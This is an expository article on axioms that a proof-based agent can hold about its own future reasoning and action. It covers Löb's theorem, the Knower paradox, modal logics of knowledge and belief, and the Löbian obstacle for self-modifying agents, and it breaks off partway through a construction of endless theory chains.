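# Axioms an agent can hold about its own future reasoning and action, and when they are consistent

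## What is an axiom about one's own future, and what does it mean for it to be consistent?

A self-prediction axiom is an axiom, in the theory an agent reasons with, about the agent's own later proofs, beliefs or actions. Two examples are "whatever I prove is true" and "if I prove that I will take the left road, I will take it". People usually make such assumptions about themselves without trouble, but an agent that reasons by formal proof has to be more careful. Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that a theory with enough arithmetic contains sentences about its own proofs. Logicians have since found that some modest-sounding assumptions about those proofs lead to contradiction, while others are true but can't be proved in the theory.

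The question matters to logicians for its own sake, and also to agent foundations, a younger field that asks what it means for an agent to reason and choose when it is part of the world it reasons about. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) contrasts two imaginary agents. Alexei plays a video game from outside it and can pick the best button to press without thinking about himself. Emmy lives inside the environment she wants to improve. Her next action is a fact about that environment, so a good enough theory of the environment implies some facts about what she will do.

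### An agent that looks for proofs about itself

Call the theory T. It consists of axioms and rules of inference, and it includes classical logic and Peano arithmetic (PA), the standard axioms for the natural numbers with addition, multiplication and induction. The agent is a program of three lines:

```
search for a proof in T that A = 1
if the search finds one, output 1
otherwise, output 2
```

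A stands for the program's output, which is either 1 or 2 and never both. A program's run is a sequence of states that numbers can encode, so "A=1" abbreviates an ordinary sentence of arithmetic. *AI cooperation in practice*, by the pseudonymous writer Cousin it, describes a slightly longer version, which looks for a proof that it returns 1, then a proof that it returns 2, then a proof that it returns 3, and returns 0 if all the searches fail.

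The program goes through strings of symbols and checks whether each is a valid proof, which is a finite, mechanical task for any one string. Under the LessWrong forum post of the same name, one reader objected that such a program could never get started, because to return 1 it must first find out whether it returns 1, and so on forever. The objection would be right if the program ran a copy of itself to see what happens, but it only checks proofs. Cousin it's *What a reduction of “could” could look like* describes a similar agent that also has the world's source code, and that agent too stops after a fixed number of steps.

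A program can also obtain its own source code without containing an endless series of nested copies, using a technique called quining. The program contains a text that describes the whole program except for one gap, and an instruction to fill the gap with that same text. Carrying out the instruction produces the complete source. Kleene's recursion theorem guarantees that any program can obtain its own code in this way.

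A real program must stop searching at some length of proof, since otherwise a failed search would never reach the third line. Proofs about such programs then have to keep track of lengths. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) avoids this by treating agents as formulas of arithmetic, which are true or false whether or not any search ends. From here on, the agent above becomes the definition "A=1 if T proves A=1, and A=2 if not". Versions with length limits behave the same way when the limits are large enough.

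The other simplification is that a self-prediction axiom doesn't represent time, even though it is about the agent's "future". A deterministic program's output is a mathematical fact, fixed before anyone runs the program, and "A=1" doesn't refer to a time. Demski's *Understanding Trust* also omits time from its formalism for agents that may modify themselves, and leaves it to each decision problem to specify that a change affects only what comes later.

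### How a theory comes to contain sentences about itself

The language of arithmetic has terms for numbers but not for sentences or proofs, so Gödel gave every sentence a number. Suppose the symbol 0 has the number 1 and the symbol = has the number 3. The sentence "0=0" is then the sequence 1, 3, 1, which we can encode as a single number by using its members as exponents of successive primes: 2¹ × 3³ × 5¹ = 270. Factoring 270 recovers the sentence. A proof is a sequence of formulas, so it gets a code number too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* stresses that the choice of coding hardly matters, provided that a machine can translate in both directions.

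A machine can check, for any two numbers x and y, whether x is the code of a proof in T of sentence number y. T contains a formula for this relation and proves the right answer for each pair of numbers. The sentence □φ, "T proves φ", abbreviates "some number x is the code of a proof in T of φ".

If T proves φ, then T also proves □φ, because T can check the proof. But if T does not prove φ, T may well be unable to prove ¬□φ. An example from Barasz and colleagues, put in the present notation, is a program whose only line is "output 2". PA proves A=2 but does not prove ¬□(A=1). A proof of A=1 would make PA inconsistent, so to rule one out PA would have to prove its own consistency, which a consistent theory of this kind cannot do, by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. PA+1, which is PA with the extra axiom "PA is consistent", does prove that PA has no proof of A=1.

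Code numbers let sentences describe other sentences. For a sentence to describe itself one needs the diagonal lemma: for any formula F(x), T proves ψ ↔ F(the code number of ψ) for some sentence ψ. The proof, as in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Diagonalization Lemma*, uses nothing but substitution. Take some F(x), say "T does not prove sentence number x". Build from it a new formula:

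B(x): F holds of the sentence one gets by writing the numeral x for the variable in formula number x.

B(x) is a formula with one variable, so it has a code number. Suppose the number is 5000 (a real one would be vastly longer). Write 5000 for the variable in B(x) and call the result ψ:

ψ: F holds of the sentence one gets by writing the numeral 5000 for the variable in formula number 5000.

Formula number 5000 is B(x), and substituting 5000 for x gives B(5000), which is ψ. T can verify this substitution as a calculation with code numbers, so it proves that ψ is equivalent to F(the code number of ψ). With the F chosen here, ψ is Gödel's sentence, which is equivalent to its own unprovability.

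The lemma gives an equivalence, provable in T, between ψ and the statement that ψ has the property F. The two are therefore both true or both false, but the lemma does not make them the same sentence or give them the same meaning. For this reason, the encyclopedia advises against relying on the phrase that ψ "says of itself" that it has F. The theorems about agents need only the equivalence.

The same technique allows T to have axioms about T. We can extend PA with the sentence "there is no proof of 0=1 from PA together with this sentence", using the lemma to turn "this sentence" into a code number. The result is a definite list of axioms, one of which is about the entire list. Being able to write this axiom down does not show whether the resulting theory is consistent. The theory also differs from PA+1, whose new axiom is about PA and leaves open whether PA+1 is consistent. From here on,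 □ refers to the whole of T, including any new axioms.

### The axioms, and the "if" in them

Write ⊥ for a plain falsehood such as 0=1, and P(A=1) for "I predict that A=1". An agent might want, or find itself with, any of these:

| Axiom | In symbols | In plain words |
|---|---|---|
| Trust | □φ → φ, for every sentence φ | Whatever I prove is true. |
| Consistency | ¬□⊥ | I never prove a falsehood like 0=1. |
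| Obedience | □(A=1) → A=1 | If I prove that I will do 1, I do 1. |
| Defiance | □(A=1) → A=2 | If I prove that I will do 1, I do 2. |
| Infallibility | P(A=1) ↔ A=1 | My prediction always matches what I do. |

The arrow is the material conditional, whose value depends only on the values of its two parts:

| φ | ψ | φ → ψ |
|---|---|---|
| true | true | true |
| true | false | false |
| false | true | true |
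| false | false | true |

A connective that works like this is truth-functional. "Because" is not, since the truth of "A=1" and "it rained" does not settle whether A=1 because it rained. Cousin it's code implements the table as a small function that returns the second value if the first is true and "true" otherwise. Newcomers find the bottom two rows odd, because a conditional with a false first part is true whatever follows the arrow. For example, "if A=1, the moon is made of cheese" is true of any agent that does 2. Logicians have proposed other readings of "if" that avoid this, but classical logic and ordinary mathematics use the material conditional.

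In the table, trust includes obedience and consistency as special cases. Obedience is trust with "A=1" for φ. Consistency is trust with ⊥ for φ, because ⊥ is false and so □⊥ → ⊥ is true exactly when □⊥ is false. An agent can satisfy both obedience and defiance. If T has no proof of A=1, both conditionals are true because their first part is false. Since A is never both 1 and 2, the two axioms together are equivalent to ¬□(A=1), the claim that no proof of A=1 exists.

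Unlike the other axioms, infallibility runs in both directions (the agent does 1 if and only if it has predicted that it will) and allows P to be something other than provability, such as the verdict of a separate forecasting routine or a belief in some looser sense. *On decision-prediction fixed points* suggests why a reflective agent might be expected to satisfy the axiom: an agent that models its own thinking well enough is, in the limit, making its decision by predicting it, and once an agent without weakness of will has decided, it has thereby predicted its next act.

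### Decree and program

Someone can add a sentence of this kind to T as an axiom, or T can prove it from the text of the agent's program. T can prove obedience for the agent above. If a proof of A=1 exists, the search finds it and the second line outputs 1, so A=1. Cousin it and Barasz and colleagues both obtain such sentences by inspecting the source code. The argument depends on how the program responds to a proof, not on whether proofs in T are reliable, so it would still hold if T were full of errors. If the second line were changed to "output 2", the same argument would prove defiance.

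A derived sentence was already a theorem of T, so adding it as an axiom cannot make a consistent T inconsistent. It also describes a program that someone could write. A decree guarantees neither. For example, decreeing A=1 for a program whose only line is "output 2" makes T inconsistent, because the decree describes an agent that does not exist.

Less crude cases are easy to miss. In the discussion of *What a reduction of “could” could look like*, a commenter proposed to describe a decision-maker with three axioms, where W is the agent's payoff:

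1. A=1 or A=2.
2. Either A=1 and W=1,000, or A=2 and W=1,000,000.
3. If doing one action implies a payoff of w, doing another implies a payoff of v, and w is greater than v, then the agent does not do the other.

The third axiom requires the agent to maximise its payoff, and adding it makes the axioms contradict each other. The second axiom gives "A=1 → W=1,000" and "A=2 → W=1,000,000", so the third excludes A=1 and the agent does 2. But another participant pointed out that since A=1 is now false, "A=1 → W=1,000,000,000" is true by the bottom rows of the table. A billion is more than a million, so the third axiom excludes A=2 as well. No program maximises payoffs in the sense of the third axiom. A program can compare the payoffs it has found proofs for and then act, but the sentences one can derive from its code are weaker than the axiom.

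One cannot tell from the formulas alone which kind they are. *Consequentialist Formal Systems* (Nesov 2012) gives an agent the two rules "if B is provable, A=1" and "if not-B is provable, A=2", where B is a new symbol with no other meaning. A reader took these for additional axioms and worried that they would break the theory, then saw that they could be lines of a program that generates proofs and returns 1 if it finds a proof of B, or 2 if it finds a proof of not-B. Nesov answered that they were both, since the program defines A and the theory has to contain the definition. That seems right, and so one should ask of a self-prediction axiom whether some program makes it true.

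### Four standards a theory can meet

T is consistent if there is no sentence φ such that T proves both φ and ¬φ. T is trivial if it proves every sentence. In classical logic every inconsistent theory is trivial, because by the truth table for →, ¬φ implies φ → ψ for any ψ, and φ and φ → ψ together imply ψ. An agent with such a theory can prove A=1, A=2 and every other sentence, so its proof of a sentence is no evidence that the sentence is true. A classical theory is therefore consistent exactly when it is non-trivial, but in logics where a contradiction doesn't imply every sentence, a theory can be inconsistent without being trivial.

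Soundness is a stronger condition than consistency. T is sound if everything it proves is true, where a true sentence of arithmetic is one that is true of the ordinary natural numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on. ω-consistency is intermediate between the two. A theory is ω-inconsistent if, for some property F, it proves F(0), F(1), F(2) and so on for every number, and also proves that some number lacks F. No two of these theorems contradict each other, but they cannot all be true of the ordinary numbers. Every sound theory is ω-consistent and every ω-consistent theory is consistent, but neither converse holds.

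The standard example of a consistent theory with a false axiom is PA plus "PA is inconsistent". If PA is consistent, then so is this theory. Otherwise PA would prove the negation of the new axiom, which is PA's own consistency, and this would contradict the second incompleteness theorem. The enlarged theory proves that some number is the code of a proof of 0=1 from PA, but it also proves, for each of the numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on, that this number is not such a code. It is therefore ω-inconsistent, and so unsound. The theory does have a model, but the model contains extra "infinite" numbers after all the ordinary ones, and the code of the supposed proof of 0=1 is one of these.

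An agent that reasons in this theory concludes that the theory is itself inconsistent, because the theory proves everything PA proves. It therefore also concludes that a proof of A=1 and a proof of A=2 both exist. These conclusions don't lead to a contradiction, and the agent can still succeed at some tasks. Barasz and colleagues study FairBot, a program that cooperates with another program if it finds a proof that the other will cooperate with it. They note that a FairBot that searches for proofs in PA plus "PA is inconsistent" still reaches mutual cooperation with one that uses PA+1, although the two theories contradict each other on whether PA is consistent.

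The damage is limited because T can prove the output of any program that halts by tracing its run step by step. If the output is 2, T proves A=2, and a consistent T cannot also prove A=1. Consistency alone therefore keeps an agent from falsely predicting the output of a program that halts. The false theorems of a consistent theory are claims that no finite check can settle, such as the claim that an endless search will eventually succeed, and "I will find a proof" is a claim of this kind.

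An unsound theory may also need only one more assumption to prove every sentence. Besides the two rules for B, Nesov proposed a scheme of decreed axioms for an agent whose utility U has a known maximum. For every sentence S and every value u, the scheme says that if (□S → U=u) and U ≤ u, then S. It was meant to make S a theorem whenever proving S would bring about the best outcome. In a comment, Stuart Armstrong applied the scheme with 0=1 as S and the maximum as u. If T does not prove 0=1, then □(0=1) → U=u is true because its first part is false, and the axiom implies 0=1. Since 0=1 is refutable, T proves □(0=1), which so far leaves it no worse off than PA plus "PA is inconsistent". But T now also proves □S for every S, so each axiom in the scheme reduces to "if U=u, then S". If T can show that U takes one of finitely many values, it proves every sentence S.

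## Can an agent assume that its own reasoning is sound?

Trust is the easiest of these axioms to defend. If T is sound, every sentence of the form □φ → φ is true, and an agent that thought its proofs unreliable would have little reason to look for them. But T does not prove every truth. By Löb's theorem, which Martin Löb published in 1955, if T proves □φ → φ, then T proves φ. The converse is trivial, so T proves □φ → φ for exactly those sentences φ that it proves anyway.

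For example, the strengthened finite Ramsey theorem is a true statement about colourings of finite sets that PA cannot prove. By Löb's theorem, PA cannot even prove that if PA proves this statement, then the statement is true.

### The proof of Löb's theorem

The proof uses four premises about T.

- **Necessitation:** if T proves φ, then T proves □φ.
- **Distribution:** T proves □(φ → ψ) → (□φ → □ψ).
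- **Positive introspection:** T proves □φ → □□φ.
- **Self-reference:** for every φ there is a sentence ψ such that T proves ψ ↔ (□ψ → φ).

Distribution holds because a proof of φ → ψ and a proof of φ together give a proof of ψ. Positive introspection is necessitation inside T, which can prove in general that it can check its proofs. Neither necessitation nor positive introspection gives φ → □φ, which would mean that T proves every truth. Self-reference comes from applying the diagonal lemma with "if T proves sentence number x, then φ" as F(x). If ψ used truth instead of provability, it would be the sentence of Curry's paradox.

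Now suppose that T proves □φ → φ. Then every line below is a theorem of T.

| Line | Theorem | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | ψ ↔ (□ψ → φ) | self-reference |
| 2 | ψ → (□ψ → φ) | from 1 |
| 3 | □(ψ → (□ψ → φ)) | necessitation, 2 |
| 4 | □ψ → □(□ψ → φ) | distribution, 3 |
| 5 | □ψ → (□□ψ → □φ) | distribution, 4 |
| 6 | □ψ → □□ψ | positive introspection |
| 7 | □ψ → □φ | from 5 and 6 |
| 8 | □φ → φ | the supposition |
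| 9 | □ψ → φ | from 7 and 8 |
| 10 | ψ | from 1 and 9 |
| 11 | □ψ | necessitation, 10 |
| 12 | φ | from 9 and 11 |

Lines 1 to 7 hold for any φ and show that a proof of ψ would yield a proof of φ. The supposition enters only at line 8. It turns "a proof of φ" into "φ", so line 9 is the right-hand side of line 1, and T therefore proves ψ.

Löb was answering a question from Leon Henkin about the opposite of Gödel's sentence, a sentence h equivalent to its own provability (h ↔ □h). T proves h, even though nothing outside h seems to determine whether it is true. This follows from Löb's theorem, because T proves □h → h.

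### A theory that asserts its own consistency

When φ is ⊥, the sentence □φ → φ becomes □⊥ → ⊥, which is equivalent to ¬□⊥, the statement that T is consistent. Löb's theorem then implies that if T proves its own consistency, T proves ⊥. This is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

This result rules out the axiom "there is no proof of 0=1 from PA together with this sentence". PA plus this axiom proves its own consistency in one line. It also contains PA and so satisfies the four premises, which makes it inconsistent. A theory with the whole trust axiom about itself is also inconsistent, because its consistency is one instance of that axiom.

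The argument doesn't show that PA+1 is inconsistent, because Löb's theorem for PA+1 concerns proofs in PA+1, whereas the extra axiom, "PA is consistent", concerns proofs in PA. There is good reason to think that no other argument would show it either, since the axioms of PA are true of the natural numbers, which means that PA is consistent and the extra axiom is true. PA+2 adds the axiom "PA+1 is consistent", and so on. Each theory proves the consistency of those below it but not its own, so an agent that uses one of these theories and wants a successor at least as strong as itself can't prove that the successor's theory is consistent.

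None of this is a reason to doubt PA. Raymond Smullyan points out in the puzzle book *Forever Undecided* (1987) that relying on a theory's proof of its own consistency would be like believing someone is honest because they say they are. Such a proof would be worthless as evidence, because an inconsistent theory would prove its own consistency too.

An agent without □φ → φ can still use φ once it has found a proof of φ. It needs □φ → φ when it reasons about proofs it has not yet found, for instance when it plans today to act on whatever it will have proved by tomorrow.

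### Reasoners who believe in themselves

The proof of Löb's theorem uses nothing about □ except the four premises, so it applies to anything that satisfies them. Smullyan replaces provability with belief and writes Bp for "the reasoner believes p, now or at some time". A reasoner of type 1 believes every tautology, and believes q whenever it believes both p and p → q. A type 2 reasoner also believes distribution, B(p → q) → (Bp → Bq). A type 3 reasoner also believes Bp whenever it believes p, and a type 4 reasoner also believes that it always does so, Bp → BBp. The hierarchy stops there, because a type 4 reasoner already believes that it is of type 4. These reasoners are idealised, since they believe infinitely many tautologies, but each added assumption seems harmless.

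Smullyan introduces self-reference with an island where every native is either a knight, who makes only true statements, or a knave, who makes only false ones. A native tells a visiting reasoner, "You will never believe that I am a knight." Let k be the sentence "the native is a knight", and let Bk mean that the reasoner believes k. A reasoner who accepts the rules of the island now believes k ↔ ¬Bk.

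A type 4 reasoner who also believes in its own consistency argues that if it ever believed k, it would believe the native's statement, ¬Bk. It would also notice that it believed k, so it would believe Bk and be inconsistent. Since it believes it is consistent, it concludes that it will never believe k. This is what the native said, so the reasoner concludes that the native is a knight, and now believes k. It notices this belief, concludes that the native's statement was false, and is inconsistent.

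Believing every instance of trust, Bp → p, causes trouble even for much weaker reasoners. Smullyan calls a reasoner that does so "conceited". A conceited reasoner of type 1 who hears the same statement argues that if the native were a knave, the reasoner would come to believe k, and k would then be true because the reasoner makes no mistakes. So it believes k and, since it now believes the native's statement, it also believes ¬Bk. ¬Bk is false, but it doesn't formally contradict k. A conceited reasoner of type 3 would notice that it believes k, and would then believe both Bk and ¬Bk.

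The visitor can avoid the problem by ceasing to believe the rules of the island. An agent that reasons in T cannot reject the corresponding equivalence, because the diagonal lemma makes it a theorem of arithmetic.

In another of Smullyan's stories, the same mechanism helps the reasoner. A doctor tells a type 4 reasoner that a cure will work if the reasoner believes it will. The reasoner trusts the doctor but has no reason to think it will ever believe this. Then a native says, "If you ever believe that I'm a knight, then the cure will work." The doctor's statement gives the reasoner BC → C, where C is "the cure will work", and the native's gives it k ↔ (Bk → C). From these, the steps of Löb's proof lead the reasoner to believe C, so the cure works if the doctor was right.

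### Knowledge instead of belief

An agent that trusts its own reasoning reaches a contradiction faster if it deals only in knowledge, which cannot be false, than if it deals in beliefs. In 1960 David Kaplan and Richard Montague published the paradox of the Knower, which Grim, in *Truth, Omniscience, and the Knower*, describes as a purified form of the surprise examination paradox (a teacher announces an examination on a day when the pupils won't expect it). Bolander (2003), in *Logical Theories for Agent Introspection*, presents it using a Mr X and the sentence "Mr X does not know this sentence". If Mr X knew the sentence, it would be true, because nobody can know a falsehood, and then Mr X would not know it. So Mr X does not know it, and the sentence is true. But Mr X can follow this argument too, and so comes to know its conclusion. That conclusion is the sentence itself, so he both knows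 it and does not know it.

To make this formal, treat knowledge as a predicate K that applies to the code numbers of sentences, in a theory with arithmetic. The diagonal lemma supplies a sentence λ:

1. λ ↔ ¬Kλ (self-reference)
2. Kλ → λ (what the agent knows is true)
3. ¬Kλ (from 1 and 2, since Kλ would imply λ, and λ implies ¬Kλ)
4. λ (from 1 and 3)
5. Kλ (necessitation, from 4)

Lines 3 and 5 contradict each other. Halbach and Rossi (2024), in *Syntax, Truth, Paradox*, attribute this version to a 1963 paper by Montague. Apart from self-reference, it uses only necessitation and the principle that what is known is true, so it doesn't need distribution or positive introspection. Replacing K with □ also gives a direct refutation of the trust axiom, which is shorter than the one using Löb's theorem. Löb's theorem is still useful because it also rules out the weaker axiom ¬□⊥ and shows which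 single instances of trust can be kept.

The agent might claim only to believe that its beliefs are true, so that the theory describing it contains B(Bφ → φ) for every φ but not Bφ → φ itself. Halbach and Rossi, following a 1980 result of Richmond Thomason's, show that with distribution, necessitation and positive introspection such an agent believes every sentence. Its beliefs are then inconsistent, though the theory describing it may still be consistent. One might instead define knowledge as justified true belief, but Halbach and Rossi show that this doesn't help if a proof justifies a belief. Line 4 proves λ, so the agent has a justified belief in λ, λ is true, and Kλ follows by the definition.

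### Do the standard logics of knowledge and belief break down?

For decades, economists, philosophers and computer scientists have nevertheless used logics in which knowledge implies truth and agents reflect on what they know. These modal logics treat K and B as operators. An operator, like "not", attaches to a sentence to make a longer sentence, whereas a predicate attaches to a name or number. The four systems below all have distribution and necessitation but differ in their other axioms.

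| System | Models | Other axioms |
|---|---|---|
| S5 | knowledge | Kφ → φ; ¬Kφ → K¬Kφ |
| S4 | knowledge | Kφ → φ; Kφ → KKφ |
| KD45 | belief | ¬B⊥; Bφ → BBφ; ¬Bφ → B¬Bφ |
| Kraus–Lehmann | both | K as in S5; ¬B⊥; Kφ → Bφ; Bφ → KBφ |

Ahrenbach (2024), in *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents*, argues that all four become inconsistent once the language admits self-referential sentences. Each has positive introspection. In S4 and KD45 it is an axiom, and in S5 it follows from the two axioms shown. In the system of Sarit Kraus and Daniel Lehmann, an agent that believes φ knows that it believes φ, and it believes whatever it knows, so Bφ → BBφ. With self-reference added, the premises of Löb's theorem are all in place. For knowledge in S4, S5 and the Kraus–Lehmann system, the axiom Kφ → φ supplies line 8 for every φ, so every sentence becomes a theorem. For belief, ¬B⊥ is equivalent to B⊥ →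 ⊥, so Löb's theorem gives ⊥. Bolander had already proved a counterpart of the KD45 result for belief as a predicate.

A defender of these logics can reply that they contain no sentences like λ. Formulas in the usual modal languages have no code numbers, so there is no diagonal lemma, and no formula is provably equivalent to the denial that the agent knows it. S5 itself is consistent, because if Kφ is read as φ, as if the agent knew exactly the truths, every axiom of S5 becomes a tautology. On the same reading, λ ↔ ¬Kλ becomes the contradiction λ ↔ ¬λ. Ahrenbach has shown that sentences like λ cannot be consistently added to S5, which is not a problem for someone who uses S5 without them.

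Ahrenbach anticipates this reply and gives two answers. One is that people who use these logics already add self-referential sentences when they define common knowledge, since "it is common knowledge that φ" is equivalent to "φ, and everyone knows that it is common knowledge that φ". But this kind of self-reference is harmless, because if Kφ and "it is common knowledge that φ" are both again read as φ, the equivalence is a tautology, and S5 stays consistent when it is added.

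Ahrenbach's other, better answer is that people understand sentences like "if I know that this sentence is true, then 1+1=2", and a logic for agents like us should be able to express them. Perlis (1986), in *Self-Reference, Knowledge, Belief, and Modality*, had argued that modal treatments of knowledge are no more secure than predicate ones once both have self-reference. Grim, in *Operators in the Paradox of the Knower*, had argued that turning knowledge into an operator is not enough to escape the paradox. The standard logics avoid it because their languages leave out self-reference.

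### What each choice costs

Bolander's thesis describes the limits of treating knowledge as an operator. An operator cannot attach to a variable, so an agent with K as an operator cannot state that Bill knows everything Sue knows, or that some of its own beliefs are false. Bolander imagines a robot whose user asks it to move a striped block it has never heard of. The robot ought to realise that it knows nothing about a striped block, and ask. With a predicate it can express this directly, as "there is nothing about a striped block that I know". With an operator it has to go through particular facts, such as whether it knows that the striped block is on the floor. The usual semantics for operators also makes an agent know everything logically equivalent to what it knows. An advantage of operators is that propositional modal logic, unlike predicate logic, is decidable, meaning that a program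 can always determine whether a formula is a theorem.

Treating knowledge as a predicate brings back the Knower paradox unless the axioms are restricted. Jim des Rivières and Hector Levesque proved in 1988 that Montague's and Thomason's principles are consistent if they are applied only to "regular" sentences, in which K never attaches to a variable. Bolander objects that this gives up the sentences that a predicate was needed for, since a modal logic could already express the rest. Michael Morreau and Kraus later extended the result to a larger class of sentences. Bolander instead draws a graph of which sentences refer to which, and counts a sentence as self-referential if it lies on a cycle. He uses such graphs to construct consistent theories that still allow strong introspection.

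An agent reasoning in T can also define a notion of knowledge without further axioms, by letting Kφ mean "φ, and T proves φ". Then Kφ → φ is immediate, and distribution, necessitation and positive introspection carry over from □, so K satisfies all of S4 even though T contains self-referential sentences. The Knower paradox does not arise, because T has no formula that picks out the code numbers of the true sentences, and so there is no F(x) to which the diagonal lemma could be applied. This counts against Ahrenbach's claim that S4 cannot describe a reasoner who handles self-reference. The limitation, which Bolander describes, is that the agent can discuss its knowledge of each sentence separately but cannot generalise over everything it knows.

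### Ahrenbach's two repairs

Ahrenbach would rather keep self-reference, and gives up positive introspection, for knowledge and for belief alike. Negative introspection (¬Kφ → K¬Kφ, and likewise for B) has to go too, because together with the other axioms it would bring positive introspection back. The two resulting logics keep distribution and necessitation, the truth of what the agent knows, the consistency of what it believes, and the principle that it believes what it knows. They differ in one axiom:

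- "Reasonable" belief, Bφ → ¬B¬Kφ: if I believe φ, I don't believe that I fail to know it.
- "Supported" belief, Bφ → ¬K¬Kφ: if I believe φ, I don't know that I fail to know it.

Supported belief is the weaker requirement, because an agent that knows it doesn't know φ also believes that it doesn't. Both axioms are meant to tie belief to some evidence of knowledge without requiring the agent to believe that all its beliefs are knowledge, since that requirement would restore positive introspection.

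Ahrenbach calls these logics "Löb-safe" and gives a small possible-worlds model in which Löb's theorem fails for belief. The model is correct, but each logic still proves a contradiction if λ ↔ ¬Kλ is added as a theorem. The five-line proof of the Knower uses Kφ → φ and necessitation, which both logics keep, and does not use positive introspection. The logics are therefore consistent only if nobody adds such a sentence. The same was already true of S4 and S5, so the new logics don't achieve what Ahrenbach designed them to do.

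A logic that admits λ must give up or restrict either Kφ → φ or necessitation. Ahrenbach considers dropping Kφ → φ but leaves it for later work, saying that knowledge without truth would need a robust philosophical defence. The step is familiar from the modal logic of provability, which Barasz and colleagues use. That logic is consistent, with Löb's theorem as an axiom and no trust axiom.

### Arithmetics that prove their own consistency

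The remaining possibility is to weaken the arithmetic. Dan Willard has constructed consistent theories with an axiom stating that the whole theory, including that axiom, is consistent. *How the Law of Excluded Middle Pertains to the Second Incompleteness Theorem* (2020) describes these "self-justifying" systems as partial exceptions to Gödel's theorem and acknowledges that there are no full-scale exceptions.

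Willard's theories do not assume that any two numbers have a product. They treat multiplication as a relation between three numbers, so a theory can prove that 6, 7 and 42 are related this way without proving that for all x and y there is a z such that x × y = z. Repeated multiplication produces much larger numbers than repeated addition. Doubling 2 ten times gives 2,048, while squaring it ten times gives a number with 309 digits. Gödel's argument requires T to prove that whenever a proof exists, a much longer proof that checks it also exists. The codes of these longer proofs are enormous, and a theory that cannot prove that large enough numbers exist cannot complete the argument.

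The exception is fragile. "Consistent" here means that no contradiction has a proof by semantic tableaux, a method that assumes the opposite of what one wants to prove and breaks it into parts until every case is contradictory. *A Detailed Examination of Methods for Unifying, Simplifying and Extending Several Results* (2011) reports that these self-consistency results fail if one adds the assumption that integer multiplication always has a result, although the theories can keep a generalised version of a computer's floating-point multiplication. In the 2020 paper, Willard finds that the meaning of "I am consistent" also changes fundamentally if one makes the instances of "φ or not φ" axioms rather than only theorems.

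Even an agent that accepted so little arithmetic could not consistently adopt the trust axiom, □φ → φ for every φ, because the five-line argument against it does not use positive introspection. A theory's proof of its own consistency is no evidence that it is consistent, for Smullyan's reason, so Willard has to prove the consistency of these theories from outside them. Such a theory also proves □⊥ → ⊥ without proving ⊥, so Löb's theorem fails for it. This is a real loss for agents like FairBot, which rely on the theorem to cooperate.

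## Can an agent trust the reasoning of the agents it builds?

An agent that builds another agent relies on reasoning it has not yet seen, because it would hardly need the other agent if it could work out every later decision in advance. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff studied this situation in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013). "Tiling" refers to a design that repeats from one agent to the next. Their model also covers an agent that rewrites itself, since the rewritten agent is a successor on the same hardware.

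The parent agent has a goal G and reasons in T. It performs an action only if it has found a proof in T that the action leads to G. One of the available actions is to build a successor that follows the same rule with a theory T′. Write □′φ for "T′ proves φ". Before it builds, the parent needs a proof of "if I build the successor, then G", and the natural argument has four steps:

1. If I build the successor, it will perform some action b.
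2. It performs b only if □′(b → G).
3. □′(b → G) → (b → G).
4. So b → G, and since the successor performs b, G.

The parent can get steps 1 and 2 from the successor's program. Step 3 is the trust axiom for T′, applied to sentences of the form b → G. The parent doesn't know which action b the successor will choose, so it needs step 3 for every action the successor might take.

Suppose T′ is T. By Löb's theorem, T proves step 3 for a given b only if it already proves b → G. The parent would therefore have to prove in advance that every action open to the successor leads to G, which would make the successor's reasoning irrelevant. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff call this the Löbian obstacle.

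The obstacle also affects more cautious designs. In *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, Fallenstein and Soares describe an agent with a safe fallback, such as doing nothing, and a clever component that suggests something else. The agent follows a suggestion only if it comes with a valid proof that the suggestion's expected utility is at least the fallback's. To approve a successor of the same kind by the argument above, T would have to prove that the successor's fallback is the worst possible policy.

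Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine is a program that rewrites itself whenever it proves that doing so is better than carrying on as it is. Fallenstein and Soares point out that it cannot prove any rewrite is strictly better, because it cannot prove that its own theory is consistent. An inconsistent machine might accept any policy, including, by luck, the best one, so the machine cannot rule out that carrying on would do just as well.

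### A weaker theory for each generation

Step 3 causes no trouble if the successor uses a suitably weaker theory. Let T₀ be ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, and let each Tₙ₊₁ be Tₙ plus the trust axiom for Tₙ, much as PA+2 builds on PA+1. These theories are all consistent if ZFC is consistent with the existence of a strongly inaccessible cardinal, a further assumption about very large sets. A parent that uses T₇ can then approve a successor that uses T₆, which can approve one that uses T₅, and so on. After seven rewrites the agent uses T₀ and cannot justify another in this way. Starting from a higher Tₙ allows more rewrites, but still only finitely many.

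Such a successor may still be faster than its parent or know more about the world. But the parent could prove some sentences that the successor can never prove, which is an odd result for an agent that rewrites itself to improve.

### The procrastination paradox

The obstacle to an endless chain of theories, in which every agent trusts the next, also prevents a serious mistake. Fallenstein and Soares imagine an agent that wants a button pressed but doesn't care when. At each step it can press the button or wait. If it waits, it is in exactly the same situation at the next step, with the same program.

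Suppose this agent has the trust axiom. It reasons that if it waits, then at the next step it will either press the button or have a proof that the button will be pressed even if it waits again. It trusts its proofs, so it concludes that the button will eventually be pressed in both cases. It therefore considers waiting acceptable and waits. At the next step it reasons the same way and waits again. Every agent in the sequence expects a later one to press the button, so none ever does.

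An agent that reasons in ZFC without the trust axiom cannot complete this argument, so it finds no proof that waiting is acceptable and presses the button. Fallenstein and Soares describe the Löbian obstacle as ZFC's way of solving the paradox. The informal argument depends only on how much an agent trusts its successor, and Fallenstein found nearly the same failure in a system that uses probabilities instead of proofs. Anyone who proposes a way around the obstacle should therefore check whether an agent using it still presses the button.

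### Chains that never run out

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff give two constructions in which each agent can justify building the next without the agents' theories shrinking to nothing. Weaver (2013), in *Paradoxes of Rational Agency and Formal Systems That Verify Their Own Soundness*, finds them clever but notes their "nonstandard flavor".

The first construction is an endless sequence of theories. Each Tₙ consists of PA and the axiom scheme "if n is not the code of a proof of 0=1 from ZFC, then whatever Tₙ₊₁ proves is true". For any particular n, a machine can check that n is not such a code, so Tₙ proves that whatever Tₙ₊₁ proves is true.

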